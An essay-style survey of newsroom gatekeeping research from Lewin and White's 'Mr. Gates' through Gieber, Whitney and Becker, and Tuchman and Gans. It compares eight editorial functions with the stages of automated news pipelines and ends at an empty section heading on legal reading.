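# What News Editors Did and What Automated News Systems Left Out

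## Gatekeeping, news pipelines and eight things editors did

Gatekeeping, in the study of journalism, means deciding which reports a news organisation passes on to the public. For most of the twentieth century editors did this by hand. They chose from far more reports than a newspaper or bulletin could hold, and they checked, cut, delayed, headlined and placed the ones they kept. Since 2002 software has taken over much of the job, first in aggregators (services that show other publishers' reports) and later in newsrooms, on social networks, on phones and in chatbots. Some of the editors' judgments were built into the software, some passed to other people, and some are no longer made. Describing these changes requires terms for both the editors' work and the software's, and the older terms come from a wartime study of groceries.

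### Lewin's gates

In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), the psychologist Kurt Lewin used interviews with 107 housewives in a Midwestern American town of about 60,000 people to study why people eat what they eat. He noted that families eat most of the food that reaches the table, so he focused on how it gets there. Food comes through channels, such as the shop, the garden or home canning, and moves along each one in steps, such as from shop to icebox to stove. "Food does not move by its own impetus," Lewin wrote. At each step someone lets it through or keeps it out, and he called that person the gatekeeper. In these families the gatekeeper was nearly always the wife, who controlled every channel except the garden, so anyone hoping to change what the town ate had to understand her first.

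Lewin also described how the forces at a gate can change direction once an item is through. A high price tends to discourage a housewife from buying a good cut of meat, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her careful not to waste it, which helps it reach the table.

Shoemaker and Vos (2009) report in *Gatekeeping Theory* that Lewin himself extended the scheme to news, writing in a text published in 1951, after his death, that it also held for "the traveling of a news item" through a group. They add that Lewin allowed that a set of impartial rules could run a gate without a gatekeeper, a point that matters more now than it did then. David Manning White, who had known Lewin at the University of Iowa, brought the idea into journalism research. White told Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, that he came across Lewin's paper by chance. After a summer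 on a newspaper copy desk in Peoria, he began comparing how different papers ran the same agency story, and the versions differed. White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, followed one editor's choices for a week.

Reese and Ballinger object that the image of a gate, which is either open or shut, leaves out how a story is built and framed. A kitchen is a better comparison because, as Shoemaker and Vos point out, the cook peels, cuts and fries the food before it reaches the table. Editors also changed the stories they let through.

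### From reporter to page

A memorandum in Schramm's *Mass Communications* (1960) follows one news item from India to Indiana. A witness notices only some of what happens. A reporter talks to the witness and decides what to write, and a city editor cuts or adds. The item then reaches a wire service, an agency such as the Associated Press (AP) that sends reports to many news outlets, where someone picks it from hundreds. An American agency makes its own selection, as does a regional or state bureau, before the item reaches the telegraph editor, or wire editor, of a local paper. Tens of thousands of reporters supply such chains, but a few hundred stories reach the wire editor and a few dozen reach the reader.

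According to White, the wire editor not only chose the national and international news for the front page and the pages where its stories continued, but also copy-edited it, wrote the headlines and usually laid out the pages. He worked within limits that other people set. The agency sent a "budget", its list of the day's main stories. In *Across the Desk*, Gieber (1956) visited wire editors at 16 Wisconsin papers and found that they relied heavily on it. Wire news got between 17 and 31 per cent of the editorial space at those papers.

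### The stages of a news pipeline

A news pipeline is a chain of software steps that takes in reports, filters, groups and ranks them, writes or rewrites them, and publishes the result. Few published systems have every stage, and some merge two or three, but the order is much the same across systems.

At intake, programs collect stories from websites and RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of publishers' latest items. Nobody reads the stories at this stage. *ORACLE* (2025) describes a system that collects Finnish news daily. *NSTM* (Bambrick, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes one at the financial news company Bloomberg that takes in millions of stories a day.

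Filtering can be as crude as a list of keywords. The ORACLE system, which looks for news that matters to a university, starts with one and then compares the meaning of each remaining story with examples that people have picked. It stores rejected stories in case interests change. Newer pipelines have a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of writing to produce text, score stories. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a small pipeline that ran once a day and had a model rate each item's newsworthiness from 1 to 5. Models tended to give higher ratings than people did. A model's label at this stage can determine much of what happens to a story later, even if the model never writes or distributes anything. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "evaluative gatekeeping".

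The pipeline next groups duplicate articles. Software turns each article into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that articles on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Someone has to choose the threshold above which two articles count as the same story. Bloomberg's team had people judge just over 1,000 pairs of articles and chose the threshold that best matched those judgments.

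Systems differ in how they handle stories whose similarity is above the threshold. Bloomberg's system keeps the whole group and shows a few key stories, each chosen because it is the most similar, on average, to its neighbours. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using LLM* (Lazebnyi, Tereshkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that discards the newly arrived story. Bloomberg's rule therefore favours the most typical account and the other rule favours the earliest, but neither selects for quality. A corrected report is also likely to look almost identical to the faulty one it replaces, so a duplicate filter is likely to discard it.

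Bambrick and colleagues concede that importance is tricky to define, and they rank stories using stand-ins for it, mainly the size of the group. They add the entropy of the group's sources, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each publisher's share of the articles. A group of ten articles scores 0 if they all come from one publisher and about 3.3 if they come from ten. This stops a single outlet from inflating a story by repeating it, but it doesn't help when ten outlets have all copied one agency. The Europe Media Monitor, a European Commission service, takes a similar approach to flagging breaking news. It compares the number of articles and sources in the last 30 minutes with longer periods, according to *An introduction to the Europe Media Monitor family of applications* (2013).

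The writing stage may copy a headline, extract a phrase, fill a template with data or have a language model write new text. Bloomberg's system extracted phrases of up to 50 characters. Its engineers noted that changing one word can reverse a summary's meaning while barely changing their quality score. In the pipeline that Lazebnyi and colleagues built, a language model fills in a fixed form for each article, and the software repeats the same request several times and compares the answers. In a test on 1,200 computer log files, not news articles, this check cut the share of responses with invented content from 18.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. It helps catch content the model invents, but it cannot detect a false report that the model copies accurately.

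Publication sends the result to a page, an app, an alert or just a spreadsheet. Correction, where it exists, starts when the source changes. The ORACLE system computes a fingerprint of each page's text. When the fingerprint at a known address changes, the system stores the new version and processes the page again. This updates the database but doesn't inform people who read the old version.

### Eight editorial functions

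An editorial function is a judgment that a news organisation relied on an editor to make. This reference compiled the list of eight below from newsroom studies, and no single study uses it. A related 1972 definition, quoted by Wallace (2017) in *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping*, extends gatekeeping to "selection, shaping, display, timing, withholding, or repetition of entire messages". The sociologist Warren Breed, whose 1955 article Schramm reprints, interviewed some 120 newsmen and found that their story conferences dealt mostly with matters such as newsworthiness and the reliability of information. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, count responsibility for the outcome as part of editorial authority, along with the right to decide and the standing to say what is true.

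1. Selection: deciding which events deserve a place. With room for one more foreign item, an editor takes the Italian election and leaves out the Greek ferry strike.
2. Comparison: choosing among several reports of the same event. Two agencies cover a train crash, and the editor runs the one whose reporter reached the scene.
3. Timing: holding a report until more is known, or recognising that it is old. A court story waits an hour for the verdict.
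4. Verification: testing whether a report is true and whose word it rests on. Someone rings the hospital before the paper prints a death.
5. Proportion: setting the size, order and mix of stories across a page or bulletin. A warehouse fire gets two paragraphs on page nine, although the photograph is spectacular.
6. Restraint: withholding or softening material that is harmful, unlawful or in bad taste, even if true. The report of a suicide omits the method.
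7. Wording: making headline and text say what the facts support and no more. "Police hold man after shooting" replaces "Police catch killer".
8. Accountability: answering for what the organisation published, and correcting it. An editor takes the complaint and prints the correction.

The boundaries between these tasks are not sharp. An editor who holds a story for an hour is exercising timing if he is waiting for the next dispatch, and verification if he is checking the story by telephone. The list also doesn't prove that editors did all of these things. Gieber found that 11 of the 16 editors he studied did little copyreading, and that most paid more attention to whether a headline fitted the space than to what it meant.

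### Dropped, relocated, encoded, silent

A function is dropped when no person or step in the new system performs it. Any pipeline that keeps the earliest report and deletes the rest has dropped comparison. A function is relocated when someone else now performs it, such as an engineer, a supplier of reports or the reader. A reader who opens three of Bloomberg's key stories to see whose account holds up is doing the comparison himself. A function is encoded when someone has written it into a rule, a template, a ranking formula or an instruction to a model, as Bloomberg's engineers did with selection and part of proportion. Encoding usually replaces the original judgment with something countable, so the quality of the substitute still matters.

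A loss is silent when nobody decided on it and it triggers no error message. Such losses can easily happen because engineers specify software by its outputs. Bloomberg's design goals were clear groups, a short summary for each, a few key stories, a ranking and an answer within seconds, all of which a tester can check. Much of editing had no output, such as keeping a story out, removing a name, or calling the police and ending up with nothing to print. White could study rejections only because his editor saved the unused copy in a box for him instead of throwing it away. A programmer who sets out to reproduce the finished newspaper sees none of this work, and so writes no step for it and no test that could fail.

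Organisations can lose track in the same way. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that judgment drifts from journalists to language models without anyone adopting a policy, through habit, trust in the machine's output and the way tools fit into the working day. They argue that judgment also drifts to the platforms and vendors that supply the tools. Even someone who looks for the gates may not find them. Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026), in *Robo-Reporters*, gave 50 journalism tasks to four AI agents, programs that search and act through many steps without supervision, all running on the same model. One design logged its own steps, so the researchers could calculate that it rejected 71.7 per cent of sources. The designs that relied on ready-made frameworks did their filtering inside the framework's code, where it was hard to see.

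### One doubtful report, two routes

In an invented case, a news agency sends three sentences at 11.40 one night. A leak at a chemical works thirty miles away has killed twelve people, according to a local radio station, and a neighbour blames a shift foreman, whom the report names.

A careful wire editor whose page closes at 12.30 wants the story, because some readers have family at the works (selection). He prefers a second agency's version, which has several people in hospital and no deaths, because it quotes the fire service (comparison). He also doubts the figure of twelve, because an accident at the same works killed twelve people some years ago and the radio station may have confused the two. He can hold the story for half an hour (timing) and uses the time to ring the fire service, which knows of no deaths (verification). The story runs as four paragraphs low on the front page (proportion),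 without the foreman's name (restraint), under the headline "Several hurt in chemical leak" (wording). If it is wrong, he will hear about it in the morning and the paper will print a correction (accountability).

The pipeline encodes selection in a filter, which matches "chemical" and "killed", and a model, which rates the story 5 out of 5. By 11.50 half a dozen websites have copied the radio station's figure. The cautious agency report arrives late and is discarded as a duplicate because it resembles the others, so the pipeline never compares the accounts. It judges proportion by counting publishers, which puts the story at the top. The model writes "Chemical leak kills 12" and leaves out the radio station because its instructions asked for brevity. Repeated runs of the model give consistent results, and the output fits the required format. In effect, the pipeline leaves verification to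 the agency, which had left it to the radio station. No step waits, and no step removes the foreman's name unless someone has written a rule about people whom a report accuses. The alert goes out at 11.52, after every stage has worked as its designers intended. If the radio station amends its page at one in the morning, the pipeline may or may not pick up the change, and a reader who wants to complain will have some trouble finding someone to contact.

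The editor in this story is good at his job and has half an hour to spare, but real desks were often less careful. All sixteen of Gieber's editors depended on the AP to some degree for accuracy, most admitted that their quick decisions were prone to error, and one often had the AP machine switched off two hours before press time. On a desk like that, the report of twelve deaths could well have gone straight onto the front page and stayed there until the next day's edition. A pipeline can replace a headline within minutes if someone has built a step to do it.

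## How wire editors chose the news, 1949–1982

White studied one week in February 1949 at a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 in a Midwestern city of about 100,000 people. Its wire editor, whom he called "Mr. Gates", was in his mid-forties, had about 25 years of experience in journalism, and agreed to write down why he rejected each agency report. According to Reese and Ballinger, the editor also taught journalism under White at Bradley University, and White recalled that the editor needed no persuading to take part.

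The paper got its wire copy from the AP, the United Press (UP) and the International News Service (INS). At about one in the morning, once his pages were made up, Mr. Gates went through the box of rejected copy and wrote his reason on each piece, if he could remember it. This added one and a half to two hours to his night. White then measured the copy in column inches, counting five lines of wire copy as one inch of newspaper. The agencies sent 11,910 inches in the week, according to White's table (his text gives about 12,400). Mr. Gates printed 1,297, roughly one inch in nine.

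### Why Mr. Gates rejected stories

White's table divides 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories into two groups. In the first group, of 423, Mr. Gates judged the event not worth reporting. White headed the other 910 "selecting from reports of the same event", which is misleading, because Mr. Gates wrote in only about 20 of them that he had used another agency's version. Of the 910, 640 are mostly about space and 172 mostly about waiting for a later report. In another 76, he called the story too regional or too far away, which is an objection to the event itself.

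Sorted by editorial function, the same notes divide roughly as follows.

| Function | What Mr. Gates wrote | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | "Would use if space", "no space" and similar (640); "too much already on subject" and similar (62) | 702 |
| Selection | Not interesting, trivial, never use, too far away, too regional | 258 |
| Timing | Waiting for later information, passed for a later story, "bannered yesterday" | 173 |
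| Wording | Dull, too vague, drags | 80 |
| Comparison | Used another agency's story: better, shorter, "meatier" | 20 |
| Verification, or dislike of the speaker | "Propaganda", "he's too Red", "sour grapes" | 18 |
| Restraint | "Wouldn't use", "don't care for suicide stories", "too suggestive", "out of good taste" | 14 |
| Unclear | "No good", "slop", "B. S.", "I missed this one" | 68 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Sixty-one of the notes about space read "late—used up", which is partly a matter of timing. Eleven of the 14 notes under restraint consist only of "wouldn't use", so just three clearly concern taste or harm. Most of the complaints about wording concern dull prose, and only the 26 marked "too vague" come close to addressing whether the words fit the facts. Nothing falls under accountability, but the box held only unpublished stories, so it would not have contained corrections.

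The notes marked "propaganda" are the hardest to classify. That week the agencies were covering the trial in Hungary of Cardinal József Mindszenty. An American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, complained that the agencies were not giving the sources of their daily trial reports, and said they should make clear the restrictions on the few American correspondents there. Mr. Gates received the complaint from all three agencies. He marked the AP version "propaganda itself", the UP version "No space—pure propaganda" and the INS version "Would pass". White thought he resented the criticism of the agencies. The reason may have been simpler, since Mr. Gates later told White that he was prejudiced against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome" and didn't help it much. The "propaganda" notes look like a check on an interested source, but rejecting the story kept readers from seeing a warning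 about how far to trust the trial coverage. The UP note also shows that an editor could cite lack of space alongside another reason, or perhaps to hide it.

White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective". Reese and Ballinger object that few of the editor's reasons were blatantly subjective, and the count supports them, since "propaganda" and "B. S." together account for 34 notes, under 3 per cent of the total. They also think White made too little of the editor's admission that he liked stories slanted to fit the paper's editorial policies. Mr. Gates named some other dislikes, including President Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer, but said he ran stories about them anyway if he had nothing more important.

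One volunteer, who knew the researcher and knew he was being studied, cannot represent several hundred wire editors. He also wrote down some of his reasons hours after making the decisions, and left the reason blank when he couldn't remember it. The method also missed bias in the stories he printed. White had an example from his own summer on a copy desk, when he trimmed the columns of Westbrook Pegler, an arch-conservative he disliked. When his managing editor noticed that the columns were getting shorter, White replied that he was sparing the readers offence. He put none of the columns in a reject box, so a study like his own would not have recorded the cuts.

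### Limited space

Over seven issues, Mr. Gates had about 1,700 inches of wire copy a night to fill about 185 inches of space. Every story he accepted kept out others, so he had to ask whether a report was better than what he already had, not just whether it was good enough. He wrote "good—if space" 154 times and "would use if space" 221 times on stories that were good enough to print but not better than the ones he had. Another of his notes, "Too much already on subject," makes sense only if he had the rest of the page in mind. A program that scores each story from 1 to 5 on its own can separate strong stories from weak ones, but its scores don't show when a strong story is the sixth on the same trial.

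Limited space also led Mr. Gates to print a different mix of stories from the one he received. Human interest stories made up 35 per cent of the wire copy that week and 23 per cent of what he printed. He used about 7 per cent of the human interest copy and 8 per cent of the crime copy, but 26 per cent of the farm news and 31 per cent of the science. This is a little surprising, because he told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way". He said he tried for variety but did not try to keep a rigid balance.

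Because stories did not all arrive at once, the system could favor an early story of middling interest over a better one that came late. On 9 February Mr. Gates rejected 247 dispatches, 210 that came in before he made up the front page and 37 after. White noticed that the notes about space grew more common as the evening went on, and that a story with a good chance at half past seven might not get in at eleven. The paper printed five editions, which gave Mr. Gates some chance to replace an early story with a better late one.

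Editors with more space to fill used more of the wire. The 16 small Wisconsin dailies that Gieber visited for his 1956 study printed 51 per cent of the items the AP sent them, ranging from 36.7 per cent at one paper to 69.4 per cent at another. These are shares of items, not of column inches, so they do not compare exactly with White's figure, but the gap is wide. One telegraph editor said he would rather run only important national and international news, but his paper used up to 80 per cent of the wire, and he found the job unchallenging. Another had relaxed his standards after two decades because the production department wanted as much copy as he could send. The effect of space is clearest in the case of a 33-year-old editor whom Gieber thought one of the most efficient in the group. He tried to choose carefully among crime and accident stories, and his standards stayed the same, but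 he could not meet them on days when he had too much space to fill.

Reese and Ballinger point out that a model in which stories are either in or out implies that more space would make the news more objective, because editors would have less to decide. On the desks Gieber studied, editors with more space did decide less, but they filled the extra columns with whatever the AP had sent, which suggests that the extra space did not make the news more objective.

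### Editors who printed what came in

Gieber wanted to know whether editors worked as they said they did. He interviewed each of the 16 editors using a list of 111 questions, watched him work, and gave him a mock wire file to choose from, without the AP's budget or limits on space. Each editor also saved the copy he rejected for a day, with his reasons. Gieber then compared the incoming stories with the values each editor had stated, and in many cases they did not match.

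The editors Gieber studied sounded much like Mr. Gates, calling wire stories "junk", "childish" and "silly". But when Gieber measured what went into the paper, he found that these opinions generally had no effect on selection. This weakens White's reading of the more colourful notes, since an editor can write "slop" on a story he would have left out anyway. By category, the stories in each paper were a "good sample" of the AP's output in the statistical sense, about what a random draw would have produced. Gieber called the press association "the real selector of telegraph news".

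Some editors were biased in what they chose. One favoured stories about railroads and another stories about accidents. Three ran labour stories when a dispute flared up but rejected reports of ordinary negotiations. Seven said they rejected or played down gloomy economic stories because their superiors disliked news that might upset local businessmen. One rejected stories about Democrats because his employer wanted him to, a kind of conformity that Warren Breed studied in the same years. Six others used headlines and placement to favour Republican news. Even so, the volume of political news in these papers rose and fell with the volume the AP sent. During a nationwide steel strike, most of the editors ran a strike story only if it was on the AP's budget.

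The editors did several parts of the job poorly or not at all. They received only one agency's wire, so they had no second report to compare it with. Most worked for what they called family newspapers, which had a policy against salacious crime news, but they lacked the time to check the copy and objectionable stories often got through. The production department controlled the flow of copy at ten of the papers. One editor sometimes put wire stories on inside pages in the order they arrived, regardless of their news value. Few had a clear picture of their readers, and one told Gieber, "I don't give a damn for the public."

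In an essay in *People, Society, and Mass Communications* (Dexter and White, 1964), Gieber reported no major differences among the 16 editors in what they selected or how they displayed it, although they explained themselves quite differently. After testing an editor on sample stories and watching him for several days, Gieber could predict his choices on a given day. He attributed the editors' passivity partly to laziness and partly to employers who asked for nothing better. He repeated the study at small dailies in Indiana and described the results, which he never published, as slightly more discomforting.

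Mr. Gates became easier to predict as he got older. In October 1966 Paul Snider returned to him, by then 63 and in the same job, and had him spend five days saving the stories he rejected. *På återbesök hos Mr Gates* (Spetz, 1967), a summary of the study for Sweden's psychological defence board, lists what had changed. The city's two papers had come under one owner in 1954. Advertising took a larger share of the paper, and Mr. Gates had fewer staff and three editions, down from five. He also had to give up 35 column inches of the front page each day to pictures of local men serving in Vietnam. Above all, he now had only one agency, the AP, instead of three.

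He received 1,971 inches and printed 631, or 32 per cent, about three times his share in 1949. "No space" was still his most common reason for rejecting a story, at 18 per cent of the notes, and four versions of "wait and see" together made up about the same share. His view of himself had changed more than his habits. He had once volunteered his prejudice against Rome, but now he said that an editor should be absolutely neutral and that he thought he had managed it. By the 1960s the paper took only one agency, so he could no longer compare three accounts and pick the best written. When the only account was poor, he had to rework it himself or do without. This loss of comparison did not involve a computer, and Spetz does not mention anyone at the paper noticing it.

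### How closely the mix followed the wire

McCombs and Shaw (1976), in *Structuring the "Unseen Environment"*, used the figures from both studies of Mr. Gates to test whether the mix of stories he printed resembled the mix he received, whereas White had asked why he threw stories out. Whitney and Becker, in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, report that the rank correlation between the two was 0.64 for 1949 and 0.80 for 1966.

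A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same things. Here one ranks the categories of news by how much of each the wire supplied, and the other by how much Mr. Gates printed. If *d* is the difference between a category's two ranks and *n* is the number of categories, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Identical orderings give 1, reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones something near 0. In White's table of 13 categories, human interest came first in both orderings, and most other categories moved by three places or fewer. Crime fell from sixth in supply to last in print, while farm news rose from eleventh to fifth and science from thirteenth to eighth. The squared differences add up to 129.5, so ρ = 1 − 777/2,184, or 0.64. Whitney and Becker give the same figure, though they describe the comparison as covering seven categories.

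The higher figure for 1966 is to be expected, since Mr. Gates had a single agency and printed a third of what it sent, but he still departed from its mix of stories. Domestic politics was the largest category he received, at 18 per cent, but made up only 9 per cent of what he printed, while crime rose from 12 per cent to 17. Snider attributed the crime figure to two trials that were getting heavy coverage across the country that week, rather than to taste. Disasters also took up a lot of space, partly because storms in Texas filled the Friday wire. Mr. Gates had to use the storm reports at once because the combined Saturday paper did not allow follow-ups to stories from Friday's evening paper.

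Other editors showed the same pattern. Whitney and Becker cite a 1965 study by David Gold and Jerry Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that all relied on one AP circuit. The study found a concordance of 0.915, where 1 is perfect agreement, between the AP's ranking of 13 categories and the newspapers'. The editors may have taken their sense of the right mix from the agency, or they may have judged for themselves and agreed with it because people at agencies and newspapers learned the same trade.

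*The Gate-Keeper* (Dimmick, 1974) offered a reason why wire editors followed the agencies. Dimmick argued that newsrooms first identify possible stories and then choose which to publish, and that journalists are uncertain at both steps. They have no physical test for whether something is news, so they look to what others treat as news, such as the AP's budget, the front page of the *New York Times*, the television networks or their colleagues. When choosing among stories, they may find that one is more recent and another happened nearer home, with no rule for which matters more, yet they must decide before the deadline. For a wire editor, the agency had already identified the possible stories and offered help in choosing among them. Dimmick drew largely on other people's research, including Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave way to a group even about the length of a line. His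 theory explains why an editor short of time might reasonably follow the wire, but it cannot show that editors with a free choice would have chosen differently.

### Two decks of cards

Whitney and Becker designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. In May 1979 they identified 52 people who selected wire news at newspapers and television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio, and 46 agreed to take part. Twenty-nine worked for newspapers and 17 for television, and they had handled wire news for an average of seven and a half years. Each received two decks of 98 cards, and each card carried the opening paragraph of what the editors took to be a wire story. The editors had to pick 21 stories from each deck, about as many as the largest paper in the two cities ran in a day.

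One deck had 14 stories in each of seven categories. The other roughly copied the proportions Snider had reported for Mr. Gates's wire, from 5 labour stories to 24 international ones. Five journalism teachers and staff rated every story for newsworthiness, and the researchers used the ratings to make the categories equally strong in both decks. They also varied which deck an editor saw first, and the order made no significant difference.

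Editors with a firm idea of the right mix should have arrived at about the same mix from either deck. That did not happen.

| Category | Realistic deck: share supplied (%) | Realistic deck: share chosen (%) | Even deck: share supplied (%) | Even deck: share chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5.1 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Accidents and disasters | 7.1 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| Crime and vice | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 16.0 |
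| Human interest | 14.3 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| National | 16.3 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| Political | 21.4 | 21.7 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| International | 24.5 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 8.7 |

When choosing from the realistic deck, editors roughly followed its mix of stories and strayed far only on international news. The number of stories they chose in each category correlated with the number supplied at *r* = 0.71. When choosing from the even deck, the same editors picked nearly three times the share of accidents and less than half the share of politics. Their choices from the two decks were unrelated (*r* = −0.05). Their choices from the even deck did not resemble the usual wire mix either (*r* = −0.41, which is not distinguishable from zero with only seven categories). Whitney and Becker concluded that editors were taking their sense of proportion from the agencies and that editors and agencies did not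 routinely share news values.

A high correlation between the mix of the deck and the editors' choices doesn't prove that anyone noticed the proportions or took them as advice, because an editor who drew 21 cards blindfold would also reproduce the mix. In the realistic deck, the editors picked between 22 and 28 per cent of the stories in every category except international, where they picked 12 per cent. Blind drawing from the even deck would have given even results, but theirs ranged from 8.7 to 22.2 per cent. The editors clearly had preferences, but these did not carry over from one deck to the other. This may be partly because the decks held different stories, and a few strong ones can change a category's results a lot when each person picks only 21. The decks also left out local and state news and anything of especially important current interest, where an editor's own judgment is probably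 strongest, and the editors had no page to fill or deadline to meet.

Whether editors took the agency's mix as a guide or judged each story on its merits, with no fixed mix in mind, what the agency sent shaped their pages. A change in the mix on the wire would then show up in print. Mr. Gates had partly made this point in 1949, when he told White that the wire services could not keep to "a strictly balanced diet" and so his paper could not attempt one. By the 1970s, then, the agencies had taken over part of the work of deciding how much of each kind of news to print, and the loss to newspapers went largely unnoticed. No publisher had decided on it, and the editors, who spent their days choosing stories, had no reason to think that anything was missing.

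Only part of the work of choosing the news had moved to the wire services. The 46 editors cut international news, by far the largest category on the realistic wire, to little more than half its share there. Newspaper editors still decided which story led the page, and how much wire news they ran often depended on how much local news there was. The change began before computers, which arrived in newsrooms where many people already treated the mix of the day's news as something that came down the wire.

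### The same mix, different stories

The editors agreed on the mix but often chose different stories. In the even deck, only seven of the 98 stories got votes from at least half of the 46 editors. In the realistic deck, 24 stories did. No story in either deck got every editor's vote, and the most popular got 38 in one and 36 in the other. From the even deck, television editors chose more politics, labour and national news than newspaper editors did. From the realistic deck, the two groups made almost identical choices, except that newspaper editors took more human interest stories and television editors took more national ones.

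Guido Stempel had seen the same thing in real newspapers. According to Whitney and Becker, he compared six small Michigan dailies in 1959 and found that only eight of 764 wire stories appeared in all of them. In 1964 he looked at 21 metropolitan papers, which each used between 11 and 34 per cent of the items on the AP's main afternoon wire. Together they used 22 per cent of the stories from Washington, 20 per cent of those from the rest of the country and 24 per cent of those from abroad, which is close to the even sampling that Gieber had described. Gieber's own editors agreed about the stories on the AP's budget but disagreed about the others, which some considered news and others considered trivia.

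Stempel later extended the finding beyond the wire desk. Paulsell and Carlson (1986), in *Stamping Out Automatons; Gatekeeping*, review his 1985 comparison of the three network evening newscasts and six newspapers, including the *New York Times* and *USA Today*. The nine outlets largely agreed on the mix of subjects but differed substantially in which stories they ran. Stempel took this to mean that people worried too much about standardised news.

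A single story that one paper missed had a fair chance of appearing in another, because the two editors differed in taste, available space or patience late at night. Such disagreement makes it hard to say what a program that selects news should copy. Forty-six working editors looked at the same 98 cards, and if a programmer had asked them for the correct 21, he would have got many different lists.

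## What editors did after choosing a story, 1955–2000

White's box of rejected copy held no record of what Mr. Gates did with the stories he kept. Sociologists learned about that work by interviewing journalists at length or observing them in their newsrooms.

Breed (1955), in *Social Control in the Newsroom*, drew on interviews at papers with circulations between 10,000 and 100,000, mostly in the north-eastern United States. Tuchman observed editors at a city daily with a circulation of about 250,000, which she describes in *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of a 1972 article. Gans (1979), in *Deciding What's News*, studied CBS Evening News, NBC Nightly News, *Newsweek* and *Time* during the 1960s and 1970s. Tuchman and Gans worked in organisations far larger than the Wisconsin dailies Gieber visited, so they probably saw more editing than most American stories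 received.

### The desk's questions

The idea that news ought to be true is fairly recent. Fuller writes in *News Values* that well into the twentieth century most American newspapers carried propaganda on nearly every page, and that most readers probably chose a paper for its slant. By the 1950s editors questioned reporters about their stories, usually briefly. In a conference that Breed presents as typical, a reporter says a car accident uptown has hurt one person, and the city editor tells him to keep it short. But several executives could spend hours on a story that touched on the paper's policy.

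A reporter at the daily newspaper Tuchman studied normally had less than a day to learn the background of a story, gather the facts and write it. He checked what a telephone call could settle and took much else on trust, because a reporter who doubted every fact would have to call a man's wife his "alleged wife". He could not verify some claims before his deadline. If a senator said that the United States was behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile, the reporter could establish only that the senator had said it. He would then ask the secretary of defence, who might call the claim false, and print both statements. Over the next few days a general, a peace campaigner and a government spokesman might add their own, leaving the reader with five claims and no way to choose among them.

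Tuchman calls such procedures strategic rituals, meaning routines that have little bearing on their stated purpose but protect the journalist from critics, superiors and libel suits. In her book *Making News* (1978), she described how reporters combine attributed facts that seem to support one another into a "web of facticity".

The label fits the missile dispute better than some other cases she saw. In one, tenants in a poor neighbourhood had gone several days without heating in bitter cold, and their absent landlord said someone was repairing the boiler. To check this, the city editor telephoned the building, learned that nobody was working on it, and added this to the story. A more senior editor then wanted statements from more tenants before he would run it, because the landlord might sue. The extra statements were partly for legal protection, but they would also have made it harder for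 one tenant to exaggerate.

Editors sometimes wanted evidence for a single phrase. When an obituary called a man a master musician, an assistant managing editor asked how the paper knew he wasn't just another player in the town band. The obituary mentioned, some paragraphs down, that the man had played with the bandleader John Philip Sousa, which satisfied the editor.

The newsmagazines had a separate staff of researchers who checked the facts in each article. Most were women, and all ranked near the bottom of the hierarchy. They had the formal right to overrule the writer, and even an editor, if they had the evidence and the courage to do so. A researcher could lose her job if too many readers wrote in about mistakes. But Gans found that she could not question a writer's assumptions, or any generalisation that research could not settle. For example, she could correct the number of arrests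 in an article about a riot, but not the writer's view of why people had rioted.

### The copy edit and the headline

At the daily newspaper Tuchman studied, a story went up a chain of editors, each of whom tried to guess what the next would want. An assistant managing editor made the final decision before publication. If he disliked something, he complained to the editor below him, and the complaint passed down the chain. Sometimes he changed the story himself, and the reporter found out by reading the paper.

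At the magazines, a finished article went to a senior editor, a researcher and the reporters who had supplied the information, then to a top editor, who might order several rewrites of a cover story. According to Gans, most disputes were about style. Editors asked for a different opening, moved facts higher up or shortened the text. They sometimes softened a harsh judgment that might bring angry letters, but they seldom asked for the opposite conclusion. They could also change a writer's point of view gradually. One writer said his top editor "just nibbles away at it" by asking for a second version.

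Reporters had their own ways of getting around the rule against opinion. Tuchman watched one cover a delegation that had gone to see a federal attorney about the killing of Black students at Orangeburg, South Carolina. Afterwards, the reporter pressed the group's minister about how the attorney had treated them, and the minister spoke first of unnecessary harshness, then of cruelty. The reporter explained that he had interviewed the minister to get such a remark, so that he would not have to call the attorney cruel himself. Readers could see from the quotation marks that the word was the minister's, but not that the reporter had sought it.

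The opening paragraph was harder to defend because the reporter could not attribute the choice to anyone else. One reporter began his account of a march against the draft with how many people marched and how many draft cards were displayed. He complained that a rival paper had led with violence, although all but two or three of the thousands of marchers had been peaceful. The rival could have replied that the violence was the most important fact. Both papers followed the rule that the most important fact goes first, but the rule did not help them decide which fact that was.

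Copy editors, not reporters, usually wrote the headlines and had to fit them to the width of the column. Because a headline had so few words, choosing each one took a good deal of judgment. Gans noticed similar judgments even in longer television reports. The news said that the Black activist Stokely Carmichael had "turned up" in one place on the day the president "arrived" in another. Journalists called young men who refused to serve in Vietnam draft evaders or dodgers, but rarely resisters. Each of these words could pass a check for factual accuracy and still imply how much respect a person deserved.

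### The legal reading

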